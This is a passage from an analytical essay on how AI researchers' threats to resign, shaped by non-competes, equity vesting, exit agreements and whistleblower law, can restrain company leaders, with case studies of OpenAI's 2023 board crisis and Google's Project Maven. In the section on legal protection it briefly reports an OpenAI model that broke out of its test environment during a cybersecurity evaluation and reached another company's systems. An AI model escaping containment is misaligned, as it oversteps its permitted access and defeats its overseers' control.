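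This suggests that an employer can usually absorb the loss of one inventor, though the inventor's closest collaborators can't. The damage also builds up over years, so a leader who cares mainly about the next product release may give it little weight. Even the highest German estimate is less than three years' salary, which wouldn't deter a controlling shareholder from a decision worth billions. The workers who had died in that study's sample earned about €32,000 on average, and a leading AI researcher could cost far more to replace. But in most cases one person's threat to resign probably isn't enough to restrain a leader.

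Neither study can show what happens when half a research team leaves at once. Jäger and colleagues excluded firms with more than one death in a year. In their model, each extra hire costs only slightly more than the one before, and doubling the rate of hiring raises the cost of the last hire by about 4%. Taken literally, this means losing a whole team costs little more per person than losing one member. I don't expect that to hold, because the estimate comes from firms where nearly everyone else was still there to cover the work and train the newcomer.

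Resignations also differ from deaths in that people who resign may join a competitor and recruit their old colleagues, which would make a mass departure more damaging. But staff who threaten to leave give the leader some warning and a chance to start hiring.

### Somewhere to go

Hart and Moore's chef has no outside option. No other yacht sails nearby, so he would get nothing by leaving. A threat to leave is much more believable from someone who would do nearly as well elsewhere.

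Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, give the example of Maurice Saatchi, chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors, worried about the agency's direction, tried to impose discipline by cutting his pay. He left, and took many key executives and some important clients with him. The investors had the legal power to cut his pay, but they didn't own his relationships with those people, who had become used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. Rajan and Zingales conclude that his pay may have looked excessive by industry standards but was not excessive given his power.

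Rajan and Zingales think the directors should have acted much earlier, by taking an interest in who reported to whom and who saw which clients. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) had already argued that access to a critical resource can give people power even if they don't own it. Someone who works with the resource and specialises in it gains a skill they can withhold. A leader who controls access can therefore also control how much damage any one person could do by leaving, for example by making sure that several people understand each important system.

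Owners can also make it harder for staff who leave to compete with the company. Rajan and Zingales suggest tying new products to a shared brand, giving staff shares that they keep only if they stay, and innovating so quickly that what leavers know is out of date before they have organised themselves. They thought owners needed such methods because finance had become easier to get, so a group of managers could leave, raise money and buy the same equipment. Managers are less able to do this when the equipment costs billions of dollars.

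An outside option also has to suit the reason for leaving. A researcher who wants more money can go to any rival that pays well. But a researcher who thinks the company is taking reckless risks gains much less by joining a rival that takes the same risks, and may have to choose between staying and leaving the field.

### Acting together and in time

Suppose ten researchers work on a project that needs at least five of them. The leader will change a decision if six or more sign a letter saying they will resign. Each researcher values that change at 10. If fewer than six sign, the leader goes ahead, and those who signed have to leave and each end up 4 worse off.

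Someone deciding whether to sign has to guess how many of the other nine will sign. If exactly five others sign, one more signature changes the decision and the signer gains 10. If fewer than five others sign, the signer loses 4 and achieves nothing. If six or more others sign, another signature makes no difference. A researcher who sees a 20% chance that exactly five others will sign and a 60% chance that fewer will expects to gain 2 and lose 2.4, and so doesn't sign.

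All ten could reason this way and stay silent, even though they all want the decision changed and would succeed if they all signed. If each expected the others to sign, nobody would have a reason to hold back. The result depends heavily on what they believe about each other, so the leader has an interest in keeping them from finding out what the others think.

One solution is a letter that takes effect only when six people have signed it. No signer then has to resign without at least five others, so signing is safe unless the leader punishes people for it. An open letter with a growing list of names, like the one OpenAI's staff used in November 2023, gives later signers some of the same reassurance. A leader can try to break up the group by making private offers. Winning back one person is enough if exactly six have signed, but the leader must win back five if all ten have. Even then, each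 may accept a very small offer if they believe that the other nine will hold firm.

People who already work closely together should find it easier to leave together. Jaravel and colleagues studied teams that applied for a patent in 2002. When a team member applied for another patent between 1997 and 2007, there was a 30% chance that at least one teammate was also on it, and still a 22% chance when a different organisation held the patent. Collaborators often keep working together across employers, and people who leave as a team keep much of what they would lose by leaving alone.

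Staff also have to find out about the decision. If they have a 60% chance of learning of it and a 50% chance of leaving once they know, then p is only 0.3. With L at 40, the expected loss is 12, so a leader with 15 to gain goes ahead. Secrecy can therefore make the threat fail, since the expected loss would be 20 if staff were certain to find out.

The strength of the threat also depends on whether staff learn of a plan before or after the leader acts. Staff who learn of it beforehand can bargain over it. Those who learn of it afterwards can still bargain if the leader can reverse the decision, as with a reorganisation. But once the company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, other people have copies and no resignation can get them back. Leaving would punish the leader without changing the outcome, and staff may decide that this isn't worth what they would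 lose. A leader who foresees this has less reason to fear resignations.

### When leaving suits the leader

L is the leader's loss, which may be much smaller than the company's. Suppose a mass resignation would reduce a company's value by 100, and the disputed decision would bring the controlling shareholder a private gain of 15. An owner with 46% of the shares, about what Musk has at SpaceX, would lose 46. If p is 0.5, the expected loss is 23, so the owner would give way. An owner with 13.5%, roughly Zuckerberg's stake in Meta, would expect to lose only 6.75 and would go ahead.

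A leader may even be glad to see some people go. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit is often simpler, but *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a discussion of his ideas, points out that an organisation usually learns what was wrong from a complaint and may not from a departure.

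Hirschman warned that exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave because of it, and they would have objected most forcefully if they had stayed. He noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile. Musk similarly suggested in 2017 that his co-founders go and start a company.

In the model, a departure can have a negative L. If a researcher's departure loses the leader work worth 4 but prevents future opposition that would have set the leader back by 6, the leader is 2 better off, and that researcher's threat to leave is a reason to go ahead.

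Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, works against this by keeping people in the organisation longer. Loyal members try to change things before they give up, and their threat to leave can be more effective when they plainly don't want to go. People usually find staying to argue a chore and are tempted to let others do it. But after the protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970, Hirschman added that people sometimes find it fulfilling in itself. Staff who feel that way may speak up even when they individually have little chance of changing the decision.

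Resignations can also weaken the staff's next threat to leave. Suppose that seven of the ten researchers would have signed the letter, which needed six signatures. Three of them resign separately over an earlier dispute, and the leader replaces them with people who don't object to the plan. Only four objectors remain, so the leader can go ahead with a decision that the original team would have stopped.

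## Contracts, law and pay that affect leaving

In the example of the ten researchers, the one who stayed silent would have signed the letter if resigning in vain had meant a loss of 3 instead of 4. The expected loss would then have been 1.8, less than the expected gain of 2. Contracts, employment law and the timing of pay strongly affect how much people lose by resigning, and the company drafts most of the contracts.

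### Joining a competitor

A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. It harms specialists' outside options most, because the employers who would pay most for their skills are usually competitors. Someone who trains large language models and can't join another AI company for a year may have to take a much worse job or wait.

California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses against ordinary employees since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered contracts signed in other states. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a researcher there can leave one and join the other within days. Some other states ban non-competes, some allow them only for higher-paid workers, and some judge them by whether the terms are reasonable, according to J. J. Keller's *Federal Trade Commission takes steps to vacate noncompete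 rule*. AI researchers earn far too much to be protected by a ban that exempts higher-paid workers.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, adopted a rule that would have banned almost all non-competes nationwide. The rule would have cancelled thirty million existing contracts, according to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson and Holyoak, 2025), issued when the FTC abandoned the rule. A federal court in Texas struck it down in August 2024, about two weeks before it was due to take effect. The FTC appealed, then dropped the appeal on 5 September 2025 under its new chairman. The Texas judgment stands, and the law firm Paul, Weiss explained that it prevents the FTC from enforcing the rule against anyone. The agency now pursues individual employers instead. The law firm Hughes Hubbard described warning letters that the FTC had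 sent to healthcare employers and staffing companies.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it adopted the noncompete rule, argued that taking away people's economic liberty also chills their speech, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump FTC Moves to Stop Defending Worker Noncompete Rule*. An employee who can't work anywhere else has more to fear from annoying their current employer.

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete that goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. People working on Google's Gemini models often faced six-month restrictions, and senior researchers could face a year, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. Some spent that time on garden leave, on full salary but unable to work elsewhere. Google said it used non-competes selectively and that its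 contracts were in line with the market.

Garden leave removes most of the financial hardship but not the delay. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes a former DeepMind employee who asked who would want to sign someone to start in a year, which is "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in a March 2025 post, reprinted by Windows Central, that someone at DeepMind contacted him "in despair" every week to ask how to escape a notice period and a non-compete. De Freitas worked for a rival and the same people were asking him for jobs, so he would have heard mostly from staff who wanted to leave. His post suggests that the terms kept some people at DeepMind, but it is weaker evidence of how many.

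Garden leave is much less of a burden to a researcher who wants to quit the industry in protest, since they can leave with a year's pay. But a researcher on garden leave is still an employee, with duties of confidentiality and loyalty that make public criticism difficult. By the time those duties relax, the company may have long since released the model the researcher objected to.

Employers have a reasonable case for some restriction. The law firm CMS says British employers mainly use these terms for senior executives and for people with confidential information or close relationships with customers, suppliers or other staff. A researcher who knows a company's plans may take them to a competitor, and a delay of a few months makes that knowledge less useful. If the company can't impose a delay, it may tell fewer people what it is doing, and staff who don't know about a decision can't threaten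 to leave over it. But California's AI companies have grown very quickly without non-competes, so the protection can't be essential.

### Recruiting colleagues and taking secrets

A non-solicit agreement is a promise not to recruit colleagues. Musk wanted one from his co-founders in 2017. Such an agreement hardly affects the alternatives available to someone who plans to leave alone. It mainly hinders teams, because the first person to leave can't invite the others, and researchers who depend on close collaborators may be worth less to a new employer without them.

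Non-solicit agreements usually still allow colleagues to apply for jobs on their own initiative, and allow a rival's recruiter, who has signed nothing, to approach them. A California appeals court refused to enforce a non-solicit in 2018, and several later decisions there have followed it. Courts in most other states will enforce one if they think it reasonable.

Even in California, employees who leave can't take trade secrets with them. A trade secret is information, such as source code or a method for training a model, that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Trade secret law doesn't stop anyone from changing jobs, but a former employer who suspects theft can sue the employee, the new employer or both.

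xAI did both. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI staff had taken confidential information, including source code, to their new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal secrets, or that the former employees used stolen secrets once they were there, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026).

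Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Lin refused because xAI should have investigated before suing. The case was still going when Musk told the jury in Oakland that people should have the right to work where they want. Suing people who steal is consistent with that view, but a suit resting largely on the fact that eight people changed jobs is harder to reconcile with it.

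The amended complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI. Lin dismissed it too on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to try again. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything about xAI's Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin held that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

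The ruling makes it safer for AI companies to hire from each other, which gives everyone they might hire a better alternative to staying. It helped Li much less, because xAI had sued Li separately and the FBI was investigating. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, pointed out in February that Li's answers in the civil case could help prosecutors, but that if Li refused to answer, xAI could ask the court to draw adverse conclusions. OpenAI can afford years of litigation, but few engineers can, so the chance of a suit may deter people from leaving even if they have taken nothing.

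### Shares that staff have not yet earned

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest over four years, meaning that the employee gradually comes to own them. Under a common schedule, a quarter of the shares vest at the end of the first year and the rest vest monthly over the next three years.

Suppose an employee receives 4,800 shares worth $100 each, or $480,000. If she leaves a day before the first anniversary, she forfeits all of them. If she stays until the day after it, she keeps 1,200 shares, worth $120,000, and forfeits the other 3,600, worth $360,000.

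The employee would have had to work three more years for the $360,000, so the cost of leaving depends on the alternative. If a rival pays the same salary and grants $120,000 of shares a year, the employee loses nothing by moving. If the share price has risen to $400, however, the original grant is now worth $480,000 for each remaining year, while the rival still offers $120,000. Moving would then cost the employee $1.08 million over three years, unless the rival makes up the difference. Someone who leaves the industry and gets no shares from anyone gives up the full $1.44 million.

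A company whose value is rising fast can keep its recent recruits very cheaply. The effect fades as their equity grants vest, so many companies give staff new grants before the old ones run out.

Before a company lists, an employee who leaves may also have trouble selling vested shares, because nobody can buy them without the company's consent. Some companies grant options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and often give leavers only 90 days to use them. If the employee's 1,200 vested shares were options at $20, the employee would have to pay $24,000 within 90 days, and perhaps tax on a gain of $96,000, for shares that might never be saleable. Other companies promise shares that staff receive only once the company lists or is sold, so a leaver who has served the required time may wait years for them.

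Private companies sometimes arrange for staff to sell vested shares to investors. An employee who has sold $120,000 of shares can go longer without a salary and depends less on the company's goodwill. But the company decides who may sell, so it can still pressure former staff by threatening to exclude them.

A listing can make staff more or less likely to leave. Suppose the employee values each share at only $60 while it can't be sold, because it might end up worthless. The 3,600 unvested shares then seem worth $216,000. Once the company is public and the shares trade at $100, the employee forfeits $360,000 by leaving. But the 1,200 vested shares become $120,000 of spendable money, usually after a lock-up of about six months in which staff can't sell. A recent recruit, with mostly unvested shares, therefore has more reason to stay after a listing, while someone in the last months of a grant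 may now be able to afford to leave.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Under ordinary vesting, people who leave keep the equity they have already earned. OpenAI's exit documents put that equity at risk. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported on an agreement that forbade former staff from ever criticising the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it, according to the passage that the blogger Willison (2024) quoted. Staff who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

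Many technology companies ask departing employees to keep secrets. A non-disparagement agreement goes further because it covers criticism that reveals nothing confidential. OpenAI's threat to departing employees' vested equity was uncommon in Silicon Valley, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). Some had only seven days to decide whether to sign.

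In the example above, an employee leaving after three years would have 3,600 vested shares and 1,200 unvested. At $100 a share, they would forfeit $120,000 if they signed, while refusing to sign would put the whole $480,000 at risk. Refusing would therefore put an extra $360,000 at risk, compared with $120,000 for someone who left after one year, so the longest-serving employees, who probably knew the most, had the most to lose by refusing. Ordinary vesting reduces the amount an employee forfeits by leaving as time passes, but under OpenAI's terms, an employee who wanted to keep the right to speak risked losing the full $480,000 whenever they left.

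Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused anyway. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Altman apologised the day after Vox's report, in a post that Vox printed in its next article. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's. He said he hadn't known about the provision and should have. It is only partly reassuring that OpenAI never used the provision, because a threat to cancel shares, like a threat to resign, works best when nobody has to carry it out.

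Vox then obtained company documents that made it harder to believe the executives hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But a separation letter with Kwon's signature required departing staff to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", as the blogger Hasnain quoted it. Gizmodo took the leak to suggest that Altman had known too, since he had signed documents that gave the company this power. His signature shows that he approved the documents, but he may not have read every clause. The case against Kwon is stronger because his letter stated the condition plainly.

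On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their non-disparagement terms unless the company had also promised not to criticise them, said it would remove the language from its exit papers, and apologised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Promises to keep confidential information secret still applied.

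The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI. They wrote that confidentiality agreements still "block us from voicing our concerns". Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the accompanying press coverage was that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the agreements might explain why the allegations were so limited. Outsiders could not tell whether the signatories had little to report or were not free to say more.

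OpenAI backed down because of publicity, within a week of the first article and without an order from any court or regulator. That publicity depended on someone showing a journalist a document whose existence departing employees had promised not to acknowledge.

### Legal protection for speaking

The California Legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law bars developers of the most advanced AI models from making any contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting certain risks, and from retaliating against one who does. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety and transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

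Several definitions narrow this right:

- A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff have California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 originally covered contractors too, but an analysis for the California Assembly lists their removal among the amendments.
- A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.
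- The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 does not protect telling a journalist.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Officers and directors receive the reports every quarter, but a report accusing one of them of wrongdoing isn't shared with that person. In a company with a controlling shareholder, the other recipients may still owe their positions to the person accused.

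The rules on proof are fairly generous to staff. An employee who sues must show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in a dismissal or other retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Without such a rule, retaliation is very hard to prove. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch, and gave an unrelated reason that she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues mention the case because outsiders can't establish which account is right, and other staff may decide to keep quiet.

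They also describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection under federal law, because nothing illegal had happened. SB 53 would have protected the employee only if they reasonably feared harm large enough to meet its thresholds, or a violation of its rules. A researcher who objected that one shareholder was gaining too much power over AGI would probably have no protection under federal law or SB 53.

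The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025, would cover more people and more kinds of warning. It would protect current and former staff and independent contractors who act in good faith, without requiring them to prove that anyone broke the law, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. It has no 50-casualty threshold. Workers could complain to the Labor Department, then sue in federal court if the department did nothing, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. According to Congress.wiki's summary, companies couldn't make staff sign these rights away. The bill was meant to solve the problem of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection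 Act* (2025).

The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it and had moved no further by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

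### Stronger departure rights and what they cost

Whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger, but they don't return the unvested shares of someone who resigns over a decision. A company can agree by contract to let employees keep such shares through accelerated vesting, which makes shares vest early after a stated event. Single-trigger acceleration requires only a change of control, usually the sale of the company. Double-trigger acceleration also requires the employee to lose their job soon afterwards, or resign for what the contract defines as good reason.

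Ordinary change-of-control and "good reason" clauses would seldom help staff who want to restrain a controlling shareholder. Control never changes if the same person has held most of the votes since the company began, and "good reason" generally means a pay cut, a demotion or a forced move to another city. To protect people who resign on principle, the contract would have to name other events, such as the controller removing the independent directors or the company abandoning a published safety policy. If the wording were precise, a determined leader could find a way around it, but vague wording would lead to lawsuits over whether the event had happened.

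Suppose 500 researchers each have $360,000 of unvested shares when the event occurs. Single-trigger acceleration would let them all leave with $180 million in total. The company had already promised those shares, so it wouldn't have to issue more immediately, but the shares would no longer give anyone a reason to stay. Restoring the same incentive would take another $180 million of grants. A buyer who expected this would offer less for the company, so the existing shareholders would bear much of the cost. Double-trigger acceleration is cheaper because people who keep their jobs continue vesting as before.

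Acceleration could also reward people who were leaving anyway. A researcher with a better offer elsewhere might claim a principled objection just after the triggering event. The company could limit this by accelerating vesting only if, say, a quarter of its researchers resigned over the same decision within 90 days. It would then pay nothing extra when one person left, and nobody would have to give up their shares in a protest that too few others joined. But staff near the threshold would have a financial reason to recruit more objectors, and the company would have to pay for accelerated vesting during a mass departure, when it could least afford to.

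The company would give up less by changing other terms. Monthly vesting from the first day would remove the penalty for leaving in month eleven, though some shares would go to people who stayed only briefly. A longer period to exercise options would help leavers without savings, but the company would have to keep shares in reserve for them, and American staff could lose a tax advantage. Giving former staff equal access to share sales would mainly take away the company's power to exclude them. The company could also write OpenAI's 2024 promise not to cancel vested equity into every employee's contract, so that later management couldn't withdraw it without the employee's consent. It would lose almost nothing by doing so unless it wanted to threaten to cancel vested equity again.

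## What happened when AI staff left or threatened to leave

Under OpenAI's exit terms in November 2023, staff who resigned risked losing shares they had already earned. Nearly all staff threatened to resign anyway, and the board gave in the next day. Most other departures from AI companies changed much less, even when the people leaving were more senior.

| Case | Who left or threatened to leave | Where they could go | What they wanted | What the leadership did |
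|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | About 4,000 petitioned and about a dozen resigned | Other technology companies | An end to a Pentagon drone project | Let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, with several colleagues | Their own company, Anthropic | To run their own laboratory | Carried on without them |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 747 of 770 staff threatened to resign | Microsoft | Sam Altman's return and the directors' resignation | Reinstated Altman and replaced three directors |
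| OpenAI, 2024 | Safety researchers, mostly one at a time | Anthropic, new companies or jobs outside the industry | More priority for safety work | Disbanded two safety teams |
| xAI, 2024–26 | All eleven co-founders other than Elon Musk | Rivals or their own companies | Nothing in common | Musk kept control and began rebuilding |
| Google, 2026 | A director and several DeepMind staff | Rivals, some with similar contracts | An end to military AI work | Kept the contracts |

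### The directors' case against Altman

No shareholder controlled OpenAI in 2023. The nonprofit's board had the final say over the for-profit company, including who ran it, and its job was to put safe AI development ahead of money, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* explained. Altman, the chief executive, sat on the board with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The other three directors, who did not work at OpenAI, were Helen Toner, a researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora.

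This was fairly close to what Brockman and Sutskever had asked Musk for in 2017, a group that could overrule the person in charge. In 2023 Sutskever joined other board members in removing Altman as CEO, and Brockman opposed the decision.

The board relied on Altman to tell it what the company was doing, but the directors came to think he wasn't telling them the truth. McCauley testified in 2026 that the directors had "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman gave it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. In October 2023, two executives told the board they couldn't trust him and showed it screenshots, according to her account in Gizmodo (2024). Altman disputes her account. But Sutskever, who had worked with him for eight years, wrote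 a report for the other directors that accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to trial coverage by Piedmont Exedra (2026).

The four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted unanimously to dismiss Altman, and announced the decision on Friday 17 November. They had told only their lawyers, because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. The secrecy kept him from organising the staff beforehand, but it also meant few people at OpenAI had heard the case against him.

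The directors didn't make that case afterwards either. They announced only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive that Sunday, denied that the board had removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Platformer wrote that these statements together all but exonerated Altman. Meanwhile the directors heard that Altman and Brockman, who had quit in solidarity, were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

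The executives were the first to threaten to leave. At one meeting they gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's book. The executives included Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and the board's first choice as interim chief executive.

### The letter

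Over the weekend Altman tried and failed to negotiate his return. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. By Monday OpenAI's staff were signing a letter to the board. It ended with a threat that the signatories "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They then wrote more firmly that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone and that they would take them "imminently unless all current board members resign", as quoted in Fortune (2023).

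Reports of the number of signatories differ because the list grew all day and the early reports rounded the size of the staff. Tech Monitor (2023) reported 505 of 700, or 72%. Platformer reported more than 95% by mid-afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 of 770, or 97%, by the end of Monday.

Microsoft's offer solved most of the problems that normally keep staff from acting together. Nobody had to look for a job, close colleagues could move as a team, and the leaders they wanted to follow were already there. Microsoft finished the legal work for the new subsidiary within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal. Nadella testified that matching everyone's pay and shares could have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar (2026). If that figure covered all 770 staff, it comes to about $32 million each, which very few employers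 could have offered.

Many of the staff apparently did not want to go to Microsoft. Business Insider later reported that current and former employees thought Microsoft was slower and more bureaucratic, did not want to work there, and expected to lose money by moving, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). One former employee called the threat a bluff, and others had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech's summary of the same report. These accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous people who spoke after the staff had won, so they don't show how many would have left. But the directors had to decide on the Monday, before these accounts were published, while Microsoft's offer was open and more employees were signing.

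Staff also had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the offer was due to end in early December. The money had not yet arrived, and Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. She also understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead, for up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more, according to The Information. If current staff had sold all $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each.

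An employee who cared only about this money had little reason to want either a job at Microsoft or an OpenAI without Altman. The best result for that employee was for the threat to work without anyone having to leave. Signing made that more likely and carried little risk, because so many colleagues had signed too.

The signatories gave other reasons. They wrote that the board had produced no evidence for its allegations, had negotiated in bad faith and was willing to destroy the company. The first complaint was fair, since the directors still hadn't told staff what Altman was supposed to have done.

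Toner gave a less flattering explanation for the staff's support of Altman. She said they were told that the only choices were his return or the end of OpenAI. She also mentioned the share sale, and said people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner was one of the directors who lost, so she had a motive to doubt that 97% of the staff sincerely disagreed with her.

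Two of the signatories support part of her explanation. Murati testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, but that she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Sutskever testified that he signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman, to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Once most of the staff seemed ready to leave, even someone who agreed with the directors and doubted Altman's honesty had a good reason to sign. Each new signature then made the collapse they feared more likely if the board didn't give in.

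### The board's defeat

Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board. Hetzner (2023) wrote in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that observers considered both more investor-friendly.

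The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. WilmerHale found that they acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. This is still consistent with Toner's account, because directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them can't supervise safety either. The summary comes from a board that had already decided to keep Altman, so it is stronger evidence that the old directors made mistakes than that he did nothing wrong.

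The directors seem to have assumed that the chance of staff leaving was close to zero. Suppose they valued Altman's removal at 30 and the company's survival at 100. They should then have given in once they thought the chance of a mass departure was above 30%. With 747 names on the letter, it would have been hard to believe the chance was lower, even if many signatories were bluffing. The threat also depended on the directors caring whether OpenAI survived. If they had been as willing to destroy it as the letter alleged, they could have let the staff leave.

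OpenAI's staff therefore defeated the people with legal control of the company, as Musk had told his co-founders staff could. But they did it to restore a chief executive whom the directors were meant to restrain. A threat to leave helps whomever the staff want to follow, and they may well prefer the person who built the company and made their shares valuable. If SpaceX had independent directors with the power to dismiss Musk, they would have to worry that staff would threaten to leave unless he was reinstated.

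Microsoft gained influence as well. It had no vote on OpenAI's board, and Nadella admitted at the trial that he could have done nothing if OpenAI had ignored his views. But he had just offered jobs to the entire staff, which would have made him difficult to ignore. Altman and other insiders asked him about candidates for the new board, and he objected to two with ties to Google and Amazon, according to GeekWire. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in March 2024.

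### Google's promise about weapons

Google gave way to a much smaller protest in 2018, although its two founders had enough votes between them to ignore it. The company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter in April asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to end the work, and that about a dozen people resigned. More than 1,000 academics signed a second petition. On 1 June an executive reportedly told staff that Google would not seek to extend the contract. Six days later Pichai published principles for the company's AI work, including a promise not to build weapons designed to hurt people, or surveillance that broke international norms.

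A dozen resignations could hardly have damaged Google. It was probably responding more to the 4,000 signatures and the bad publicity, either of which could have made it harder to hire and keep researchers. It also gave up little, because the contract to analyze drone footage was tiny compared with its advertising business. Even a weak threat can be enough when the leader has so little to gain from going ahead. The timing also helped, because Google had not yet decided whether to renew the contract. The work was still to continue until the contract ran out in 2019.

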